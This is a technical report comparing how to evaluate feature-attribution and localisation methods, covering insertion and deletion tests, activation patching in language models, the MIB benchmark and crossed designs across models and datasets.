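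The main objection to both tests is that a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. The probability of "husky" may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. Rao and colleagues point out that a blanked patch can also influence the network through its shape and position.

The result also depends on the starting image. Walker and colleagues ranked three kinds of map by their insertion scores, first with a blurred starting image and then with one made of random values. For a ResNet-101, the rank correlation between the two was 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.06 on satellite photographs.

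One remedy is remove-and-retrain. The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and records how far the accuracy falls. The new network is then familiar with images that have gaps. But the test measures the new network's accuracy, while the maps explain the old network, a problem Tan also raises. Suppose a husky's ears and muzzle identify it equally well, and the old network used only the ears. A correct map marks the ears, but after they are removed, the new network can learn to use the muzzle. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the correct map gets a poor score.

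Filling removed areas more realistically allows the test to keep the original network. A blurred patch is less strange than a black one, and a generative model can fill the area with something that looks natural. However, the generative model may replace a missing ear with another ear, which restores the evidence the test was meant to remove.

### What a ranking cannot show

Insertion and deletion use a map's scores only to rank the pixels. If noise changes the husky scores from 8, 4, 3 and 1 to 8, 7, 6 and 5, the program still restores the patches in the same order, and the area is still 0.64. But the last patch now appears to matter more than half as much as the first, when its real effect is an eighth as large.

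In general, if $a$ is the map, $e$ is the noise and a test's result depends only on the order of the scores, then

$$\text{order}(a + e) = \text{order}(a) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{result}(a + e) = \text{result}(a)$$

Such a test can also miss noise that changes the pixels' ranking. If thousands of background pixels don't affect the output, speckle among them leaves the curve unchanged as long as they all rank below the pixels that do.

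Walker and colleagues address this with Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). They rescale the insertion curve to run from 0 to 1 and call it the model response. At each step they also compute the share of the map's total score that the restored pixels hold, which they call the density response. The area between the two curves is a penalty:

$$\text{MAS}_{\text{insertion}} = \text{area}(\text{model response}) - \text{area}(|\text{model response} - \text{density response}|)$$

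In the husky example, the rescaled model response is 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.94 and 1. The original scores add up to 16, and their running shares match the model response, so the penalty is zero and the MAS score is 0.67. The noisy scores have running shares of 0, 0.31, 0.58, 0.81 and 1. Their penalty is 0.12, which lowers the MAS score to 0.55.

Walker and colleagues compared a variant of Integrated Gradients with Guided Backpropagation on one photograph of a warplane. The Integrated Gradients variant had the higher ordinary insertion score, 0.992 against 0.975. After subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 respectively, MAS gave them 0.809 and 0.908, reversing the order. Walker and colleagues present this as the expected result because the Guided Backpropagation map is less noisy. But Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights, so a clean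 appearance is weak evidence that MAS ranked the maps correctly.

MAS also penalises some correct maps when patches can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two patches is enough for the network to recognise the husky. The model response reaches 1 with the first patch, but a Shapley map gives each patch half of the total score, so it incurs a penalty. A map that gives the whole score to one patch avoids the penalty, even though the model's behaviour does not justify that concentration.

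### Scores from different models

Insertion and deletion scores also depend on how confident and fragile the model is. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a vision transformer, then trained the pruned networks to imitate the original. The table gives the average scores for one attribution method on 2,000 photographs. "Gain" is how much better the map scored than a random order.

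| | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full photograph | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.524 |
| Insertion | 0.599 | 0.557 | 0.321 |
| Insertion divided by confidence | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Insertion in random order | 0.394 | 0.301 | 0.082 |
| Insertion gain | 0.205 | 0.256 | 0.239 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.076 |
| Deletion gain | 0.178 | 0.117 | 0.006 |

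The two usual corrections to the insertion score give opposite results. Pruning seems to have made the maps worse when the score is divided by confidence, but better when it is measured as a gain over random maps. The raw deletion score suggests a large improvement, but the deletion gain over random maps nearly disappears.

Zhang attributes the lower deletion scores to fragility. The heavily pruned network loses confidence when almost any pixels are missing, so a random order also gives a low deletion score, and the map can improve on it only slightly. For insertion, the same fragility lowers the random score from 0.394 to 0.082, so the map can beat it by a wider margin.

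The correction for chance used earlier for agreement can help here. Dividing the insertion gain by the difference between confidence on the full photograph and the random score gives 0.54 for the original network, 0.57 at 70 per cent pruning and 0.54 at 90 per cent, so pruning made almost no difference on this measure. The measure allows for both confidence and fragility, although that confidence is not a strict ceiling, since part of a photograph can get a higher probability than the whole.

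Extra training alone also changed the scores. When Zhang trained the original network further on labelled images without pruning it, confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.89 and insertion from 0.60 to 0.71. A network's confidence and fragility are the same for every method tested on it, so these effects matter mainly when a study compares scores across networks.

### Cutting the connection to part of the input

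If a researcher knows that part of an image cannot have affected the output, any attribution score there is an error. Rao and colleagues set up such a test with a 2×2 grid of photographs. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each one its own classifier, so the output for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so the test can detect methods that highlight every object of that class whether or not the output depends on it.

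| Method | Result with disconnected photographs |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | Near-perfect at every layer |
| LRP | Near-perfect, but an equivalent network could be built on which it fails |
| Occlusion | Good; slightly worse at later layers |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | Marks both photographs of the repeated class |
| Layer-CAM at the last layer | Avoids Grad-CAM's error |
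| RISE | Poor at every layer |

Grad-CAM's error follows from its formula. Suppose one feature map responds to husky ears and has the value 2 at both huskies. The gradient is 1 in the top-left quarter and 0 elsewhere, because only that quarter is connected to the output. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which gives 0.25, and multiplies the entire feature map by it. Both huskies get a score of 0.5, although only one could have influenced the output. Layer-CAM weights each position by its own gradient, so the disconnected husky gets a score of 0.

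Methods based on gradients at the pixels pass this test easily because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. Their maps can still be full of speckle inside the correct photograph, which the test cannot detect.

### A network built by hand

A network trained on artificial images may not use the features its designer intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set all 675,033 parameters of a second network by hand.

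This network identifies which colour covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a dark background. It detects each colour and counts its pixels. Every pixel of the winning colour supports the answer equally, every pixel of another patch colour is evidence against it, and the background has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues compare each map with this known answer using

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

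where $a_j$ is the pixel's score, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is 1 for a relevant pixel and 0 otherwise. Precision is the same quantity as the energy score from the previous section. Recall is low if a map misses relevant pixels or gives most of them tiny scores beside one large peak. A method passes if the harmonic mean of the two, known as the F1 score, is at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
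|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Pass with the background colour as baseline; fail with black |
| LIME | Passes with two ways of dividing the image into patches; fails with a third |
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks | Passes if signs are ignored; fails for supporting or opposing pixels alone |
| Grad-CAM | Passes for supporting pixels, against a blurred answer |
| IBA, which masks activations inside the network | Passes on the same terms as Grad-CAM |
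| ExPerturb, which searches for the best mask over the image | Passes on the same terms, but with low precision |

The background was nearly black, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Setting the baseline to 0 instead of 20 made two methods fail. Most of the other failures also came from a setting or the treatment of signs.

Failing this test shows that a method can go wrong on at least one network, but a method that passes may still fail on others. The test network also puts methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage, because a detector for the value 127 responds only to values between 126 and 128, so the output is flat almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues say that the network does not fully resemble a trained one.

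When the correct attributions are known, researchers can also check the tests used to rank attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by their F1 scores for supporting pixels, then by three tests that alter the image. The third test, Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes in proportion to their summed scores. Zhang and colleagues used two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might.

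| Rank correlation with the known answer | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Network reacts unpredictably | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

In the second version, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one, so unfamiliar inputs can seriously distort an insertion test. Sensitivity-n did best in both versions, and it is the only one of the three tests that uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

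### When sharpening costs faithfulness

The sign-language study by Ahmed and Syfullah directly compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients separately at each position instead of averaging them evenly. On this network, Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps that fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The table gives the results on 200 test images.

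| Order or map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop in confidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

The sharper maps did worse on all three measures. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so a map confined to the fingers leaves some of it out.

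The drop in the last column is the weakest evidence. It is measured by multiplying the photograph by the map and running the network on the result. A sharp map darkens most of the photograph, whereas a map with the value 1 everywhere causes no drop, so this measure inherently favours broad maps. Deletion and insertion are fairer because they change the same number of pixels for both methods. But the two methods weight the network's features differently, so the gap may not come from sharpness alone. The experiment also covers only one network.

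Sharpening one map in steps would isolate the effect of sharpness. Cubing the husky scores turns 8, 4, 3 and 1 into 512, 64, 27 and 1, which raises the top patch's share from 50 to 85 per cent. The order stays the same, so the insertion and deletion scores do not change, but MAS falls from 0.67 to 0.52. Setting the two lowest original scores to zero removes a quarter of the total, yet if the program breaks the resulting tie at random, the insertion score drops only from 0.64 to 0.63 on average. Rank-based tests can therefore understate how much sharpening distorts a map.

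Sharpening a map can make it more faithful to the model. If the last two patches had no effect on the husky probability, their scores of 3 and 1 would be errors, and setting them to zero would remove those errors while sharpening the map.

### When smoothing costs faithfulness

SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version of the network. Smoothing helped with the rippled gradients discussed earlier, but it is harmful when the network relies on a narrow range of values, as the hand-built network does. When the noise has a standard deviation of 38, or 15 per cent of the pixel range, all three colour channels of a pixel stay within the detector's range in fewer than one sample in 100,000, so the smoothed network hardly detects the colour.

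Blurring a finished map creates a different problem by moving scores from pixels that mattered to neighbours that may not have. If the output depends on a single pixel, an even blur over a 3×3 square leaves eight ninths of the score on pixels with no effect. On Rao and colleagues' disconnected grids, the wide blur that had greatly improved localisation on the ordinary grids slightly lowered it, because scores spread across the borders between photographs.

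The benefit of blurring also depended on the architecture. Blurring improved Gradient×Input on VGG19, but not on a version with batch normalisation layers, which recentre activations around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring effectively randomises the signs of individual contributions, so adding neighbouring scores no longer separates supporting from opposing evidence.

Blurring does little harm when the user only needs to know which region mattered. Away from the map's edges, it barely changes the total score of any area much wider than the blur, and errors with opposite signs cancel. But it does change the total for anything narrower than the blur, such as a small lesion.

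## Comparing methods that locate behaviour inside language models

Smoothing involves the same trade-off when a map's cells are parts of a language model instead of pixels. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds an internal state, a list of numbers, for every word position. Two kinds of component update these states. Attention heads copy information between positions, and MLPs transform each position's state separately. A map over layers and word positions scores how much each state or component contributed to the output, and researchers usually look for its peak.

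### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
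3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state with the saved one.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied state matters for that answer. Let $D$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0.8 in the patched run. The effect is 4.8/8 = 0.60. Repeating the patched run for every layer and position gives the effect at each point on the map.

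This takes one run per cell, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\text{effect on } m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $m$ is the output measure, $a$ is the state, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that this linear estimate is often poor. With the first section's function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, patching a component from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 2. Averaging gradients between the two values, as Integrated Gradients does, largely corrects this. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists other known failures, including effects that cancel and a bias from the softmax, which turns an attention head's scores into weights that sum to 1.

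The direction of the patch also affects the measured effect. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris". Copying one head's clean state into the corrupted run restores the answer, so each head gets an effect of 1. Copying one head's corrupted state into the clean run changes nothing, so each gets 0. If the answer requires both heads, the first patch gives 0 and the second gives 1. A study comparing two methods should therefore patch in the same direction for both.

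### Height, width and spread

Three numbers describe a peak over layers. Peak height is the largest effect. Peak width is the number of neighbouring layers, including the peak, with an effect of at least half that height. Spread across prompts is the standard deviation of the peak's layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average over three neighbouring layers | – | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 | – |

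The original effects peak at layer 3, with a height of 0.60 and a width of one layer. Averaging lowers the peak to 0.28, widens it to three layers and makes layers 3 and 4 tie. They tie because both of their windows contain layers 3 and 4, and the remaining layer in each window has an effect of 0.10. If the effect at layer 5 were 0.11, the averaged peak would move to layer 4, even though layer 4's own effect is only a quarter of layer 3's.

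*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts. The peak fell at layers 16, 12 and 20, a standard deviation of 4 layers. Averaging maps from different prompts hides this spread. If each of the three maps had a peak one layer wide and 0.60 high, and was zero elsewhere, their average would have three peaks of 0.20. A wide or flat average can therefore come from narrow peaks in different places, so a study should measure each prompt's peak before averaging.

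These maps also need a control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated states for comparison. The largest effect among these patches shows how high a peak can get without the relevant information. The control should cover as many cells as the real map, because the maximum of many small random effects grows with their number.

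### How the settings move the peak

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, and the other swaps in a similar subject. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they patched five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last word of the subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. When they varied the number of MLPs patched together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

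Noise may break the mechanism that the researcher wants to locate, so its higher peak does not make it the better choice. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name "Mary". They gave that name 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, while noise split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the copying heads brought back the whole effect after a swap (1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping where a suitable replacement exists.

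The words chosen for corruption also affect which heads a study finds. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three copying heads when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

The choice of output measure can change which text position shows the largest effect. With noise, the total effect at the subject's last position was 1.74 times that at its middle positions when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. With swapped subjects, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

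Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the name task, the swap had already lowered the right name's probability to 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. The test required a drop of 0.027 to detect a head, and one head known to work against the answer caused a drop of only 0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it detected this head.

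Different measures can produce similar maps. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared two measures on a task about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B. One measured how much the whole output distribution shifted, and the other measured similarity to a chosen internal state. The maps were nearly identical by eye, but the comparison covers only one task and one model.

Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers and found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects in each window. They suggest that joint patching stops corrupted information from entering between the patched layers, or that the layers together perform a computation that none performs alone. They recommend patching single layers first.

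Later studies suggest that a larger window is not necessarily better. *Layer of Truth* (2025) patched models that gave wrong answers after further training on false statements. Patching windows of three layers did not consistently restore the correct answer better than patching the strongest single layer. *CRAFT* (2026) varied the number of word positions patched around the answer in medical models that read images and text. A window of eight positions was the most robust setting. Some other settings gave smoother curves across the layers, but *CRAFT* attributes most of that smoothness to patching too much.

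### Editing at the peak

If a map shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduces correctly. They traced each fact using noise and windows of five layers, then used the editing method ROME at nine layers in turn to replace it with a false one. They scored each edit by the gain in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible gain.

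The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in this score. Adding the traced effect raised the figure to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger traced effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Much of the variance behind the 94.7 per cent figure probably lies between the last layer and the others, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. That left little else for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

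Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored at others. If so, the layers that store information may differ from those where edits work best, and the traced map could still be correct. Tracing also gave useful guidance about word positions, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last position than elsewhere. However, if an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at the traced peak is weak evidence that the peak is in the right place.

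Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing, a gradient method and switching off MLPs agreed closely on where each model recalls facts. Across layers, the traced effect correlated with editing success at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Even the 0.98 correlation is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because it measures whether the traced effect and editing success vary together across layers, whereas they asked whether the traced effect predicts which individual facts are easy to edit at a given layer.

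*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers of Gemma3 to edit. Edits succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time at the traced layers, 94.8 per cent at the last three layers and 96.0 per cent at layers chosen separately for each input. On one measure of generalisation, the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three 70.9. Choosing layers for each input did best on that measure, at 76.3, but worst on a second one. Some researchers still select layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total traced effect.

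### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare localisation methods on the same models, tasks and prompts. One part tests how well a method finds a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that performs a task. Each method scores the connections, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones at several circuit sizes. It then replaces everything outside the circuit with its values from a different prompt. For a circuit $C$ and the full model $N$, the share of behaviour recovered is

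$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything replaced. Two scores summarise $f$ over circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer, even if the circuit favours it more strongly than the full model does. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. The table gives CMD for six methods and a random control. "Names" is the task with Mary and John.

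| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching, connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, averaging gradients between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| The same, averaging gradients between internal states | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
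| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging gradients between inputs works best overall. Its lead over plain attribution patching is small on CMD, where it averages 0.07 compared with 0.08 over all 11 combinations of task and model. Its lead is larger on CPR. On the names task with Gemma-2, for example, it scored 3.20 compared with 1.29.

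Activation patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly. It also did worse on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where each method was scored on the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Activation patching scored 0.28, the random control 0.44 and the best approximation 0.81. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for activation patching because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together, a problem that the approximations share.

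The benchmark's ranking puts methods that score whole components at a disadvantage, because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, since those with up to a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the area it measures. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5 per cent of the connections and everything from 10 per cent would still score about 0.075.

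The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find a single concept, such as which answer is correct, in the model's internal states. Distributed alignment search learns the directions that encode the concept, while a simple control swaps the entire state. For the answer to easy science questions in Gemma-2, distributed alignment search averaged 88 per cent accuracy across layers and the control averaged 63 per cent, but at each method's best layer the control scored higher, with 100 per cent against 94. Features from sparse autoencoders, which split a state into many rarely active parts, did no better than the state's original dimensions.

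*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up contest in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods and got the highest CPR on all three combinations of model and task it entered, including 2.43 for names in GPT-2. All three used the two smallest models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5.

Another team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, dealt with spread across prompts directly. They found that some connections got positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others, so they resampled the training data many times and removed connections whose sign kept changing. Together with two changes to how they selected connections, this gave some of the lowest CMD scores in the contest, including 0.01 for names in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple choice in Llama-3.1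 the method scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues write that every entry matched or beat the strongest baselines, but their table shows otherwise. A third team's method scored 0.57 for names in Qwen-2.5, not far from random scores.

### Peaks over word positions

Attribution over the input text also has peaks, a recency peak on the last words and a primacy peak on the first. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) compared these peaks for two tasks. The first was predicting the next word, and the second was using a linear model on the language model's internal states to predict brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. For both tasks, they attributed the prediction error to the words in seven language models with Integrated Gradients, then repeated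 this with Gradient×Input and SmoothGrad.

To find the important words, the researchers took the smallest set of words that held 60 per cent of the total attribution and counted how often each position appeared in it. The table shows which patterns persisted when the method changed.

| Pattern | Integrated Gradients | Gradient×Input | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word: recency peak | Present | Survives | Survives |
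| Next word: primacy peak | Present except in Mamba-1.4B | Survives, and appears in Mamba-1.4B | Survives, and appears in Mamba-1.4B |
| Brain scans: broad recency peak | Present in most models | Survives | Broader in three models |
| Primacy weaker for brain scans than for the next word | Generally holds | Generally holds | Reversed in Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Zamba2-1.2B |
| Repeated peaks along the text in Llama3.2-1B | Present | Survive | Disappear |

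The recency peak for next-word prediction is the most secure result. The primacy peak for that task also held up, but it depends on the cut-off. With only the top 10 per cent of attribution, recency dominated both tasks. The claim that brain prediction relies less on early words is weaker, because SmoothGrad gave the opposite result in three models.

Proietti and colleagues attribute the repeated peaks in Llama3.2-1B to an interaction between the model and the text, amplified by gradient noise. The peaks also disappeared with shorter contexts and with a second set of stories, so they are not a fixed property of the model. SmoothGrad's result alone does not show that the peaks were noise, because smoothing can flatten real peaks too. The comparison also changed the accuracy of the calculation, since SmoothGrad averaged five noisy Integrated Gradients maps with five steps each, whereas the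 main analysis used 20 steps.

They measured the width of these patterns with a standard deviation, where $a_i$ is the score of a word, $d_i$ is its distance from the end of the text and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance weighted by score:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{\sum_i a_i}}$$

This measure cannot distinguish one broad peak from two narrow ones. For example, $\sigma$ is 50 when half the score is on the last word and half on a word 100 positions earlier, but also when the score is spread evenly over about 173 words. $\sigma$ was usually larger for next-word prediction, even though both of its peaks were narrow, and Proietti and colleagues attribute this to the primacy peak. A study of positional peaks should therefore count the peaks and report the width of each.

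In two of the models, shortening the context from 640 words to 80 preserved the overall shape of the peaks. For next-word prediction, it also largely preserved the order of scores among the words common to both contexts, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. For brain prediction, the correlation was only 0.44, and the sets of important words hardly overlapped unless they were very large, so the recency peak remained but was made up of mostly different words.

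## Checking whether a ranking holds across models and datasets

Some of those peaks over word positions appeared in one language model but not in another. Rankings of attribution methods can also be specific to one model. If Grad-CAM beats occlusion on 10,000 photographs with one network, the result is reliable for that network, but it is only one observation about networks in general.

### The crossed design

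To test whether a ranking holds across models and datasets, researchers should use a crossed design, which runs every method on every model and every dataset with matching layers and baselines. If one method ran only on VGG19 and another only on ResNet-50, no analysis could separate the effect of the method from that of the network. Photographs and X-rays have different classes, so researchers usually train each architecture separately on each dataset. The design then crosses datasets with architectures rather than with individual trained networks.

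The scores should also stay paired by image, because some images are easy for every method. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, and two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.82. The difference between their scores on the same image then has a standard deviation of 0.15. With 200 images, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average difference is 0.02 with pairing and 0.05 without it.

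Images are only one source of variation. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average difference between two methods over $M$ models, $D$ datasets and $n$ images per dataset. Its variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\bar\Delta) \approx \frac{\sigma_M^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_{MD}^2}{MD} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{Dn}$$

Here $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_D$ are how much the difference varies between models and between datasets, $\sigma_{MD}$ is the extra variation between particular combinations, and $\sigma_I$ is the variation between images after averaging over the models. Suppose there are three models and two datasets of 200 images each, with $\sigma_M = 0.06$, $\sigma_D = 0.04$, $\sigma_{MD} = 0.03$ and $\sigma_I = 0.10$. The images then account for about 1 per cent of the variance, so using ten times as many would hardly reduce it.

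### Four methods on three models

The table gives invented results for the photographs in the hypothetical study. Each entry is a method's average insertion gain over a random order, with its rank on that model in brackets.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 (1) | 0.28 (1) | 0.22 (2) | 4 |
| Occlusion | 0.24 (2) | 0.23 (2) | 0.27 (1) | 5 |
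| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.20 (3) | 0.18 (3) | 0.19 (3) | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 (4) | 0.10 (4) | 0.11 (4) | 12 |

Kendall's $W$ measures how well several rankings agree. It is 1 if all models rank the methods identically, and unrelated rankings give $1/M$ on average. With $K$ methods and rank sums $R_i$,

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{M^2 (K^3 - K)}$$

The mean rank sum $\bar R$ is 7.5, so the squared deviations are 12.25, 6.25, 2.25 and 20.25, which add up to 41. That gives $W = 12 \times 41 / (9 \times 60) = 0.91$. Three random rankings of four methods would agree at least this well less than 2 per cent of the time.

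Yet the best method differs between models. $W$ gives every position equal weight, so it would also be 0.91 if the two worst methods had swapped places on GoogLeNet instead of the two best. A study meant to choose one method should therefore report the top method on each model as well as $W$.

A bootstrap over images estimates how much the results depend on which images were sampled:

1. Draw 200 images from the original 200 at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
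2. Keep all 12 scores of each drawn image together, and recompute the averages.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Averaged over the three models, Grad-CAM leads occlusion by 0.02. If that lead has a standard deviation of 0.10 between images, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.034, which excludes zero, so a paper could report that Grad-CAM is significantly better. But on GoogLeNet alone, Grad-CAM trails by 0.05. With the standard deviation of 0.15 from earlier, that interval runs from −0.07 to −0.03. It also excludes zero, so the reversal is as well established as the overall lead. With 2,000 images, the overall interval would narrow to between 0.016 and 0.024. The lead would look even more secure, but it still would not apply to GoogLeNet.

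The result is very different if we treat the models as the sample. Grad-CAM's leads over occlusion on the three models are 0.06, 0.05 and −0.05, and a standard $t$ interval for the mean lead runs from −0.13 to 0.17. Occlusion comes out ahead in seven of the 27 equally likely ways to resample the three models.

### How many models and datasets

There is no fixed minimum number of models for checking a ranking, but a simple calculation gives a rough guide. If neither of two methods has an advantage across models in general, one of them will still win on all three models in a study 25 per cent of the time. With six models, this falls to 3 per cent. A claim that one method generally beats another therefore needs at least six models, even if that method wins on all of them. The same reasoning applies to datasets. If the winner varies, the claim needs many more models. Detecting an average lead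 of 0.02 that varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.06 would take nearly 40.

The models also need to differ from one another. Six versions of ResNet, or six checkpoints from one training run, are closer to one observation than to six. Training six architectures on each of six datasets means training 36 networks, so most studies can support only a narrower claim about the networks they tested. That is often enough, for example when a hospital uses one classifier and needs to know which method works on it. A large sample of the hospital's own images is the right evidence for that question.

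### The LATEC benchmark

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest crossed comparison in this report. The benchmark covers 17 methods and 20 measures: 11 of faithfulness, six of stability and three of concentration, which the paper calls complexity. The inputs are ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes such as organ scans, and point clouds, which describe an object's surface as a set of points. Each kind of input has three datasets and three architectures.

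The three methods that use attention weights work only on transformers, and the Grad-CAM family was not applicable to point clouds. This leaves 7,560 combinations of method, model, dataset and measure. LATEC's published data contain 378,000 scores, so each combination has only 50 inputs.

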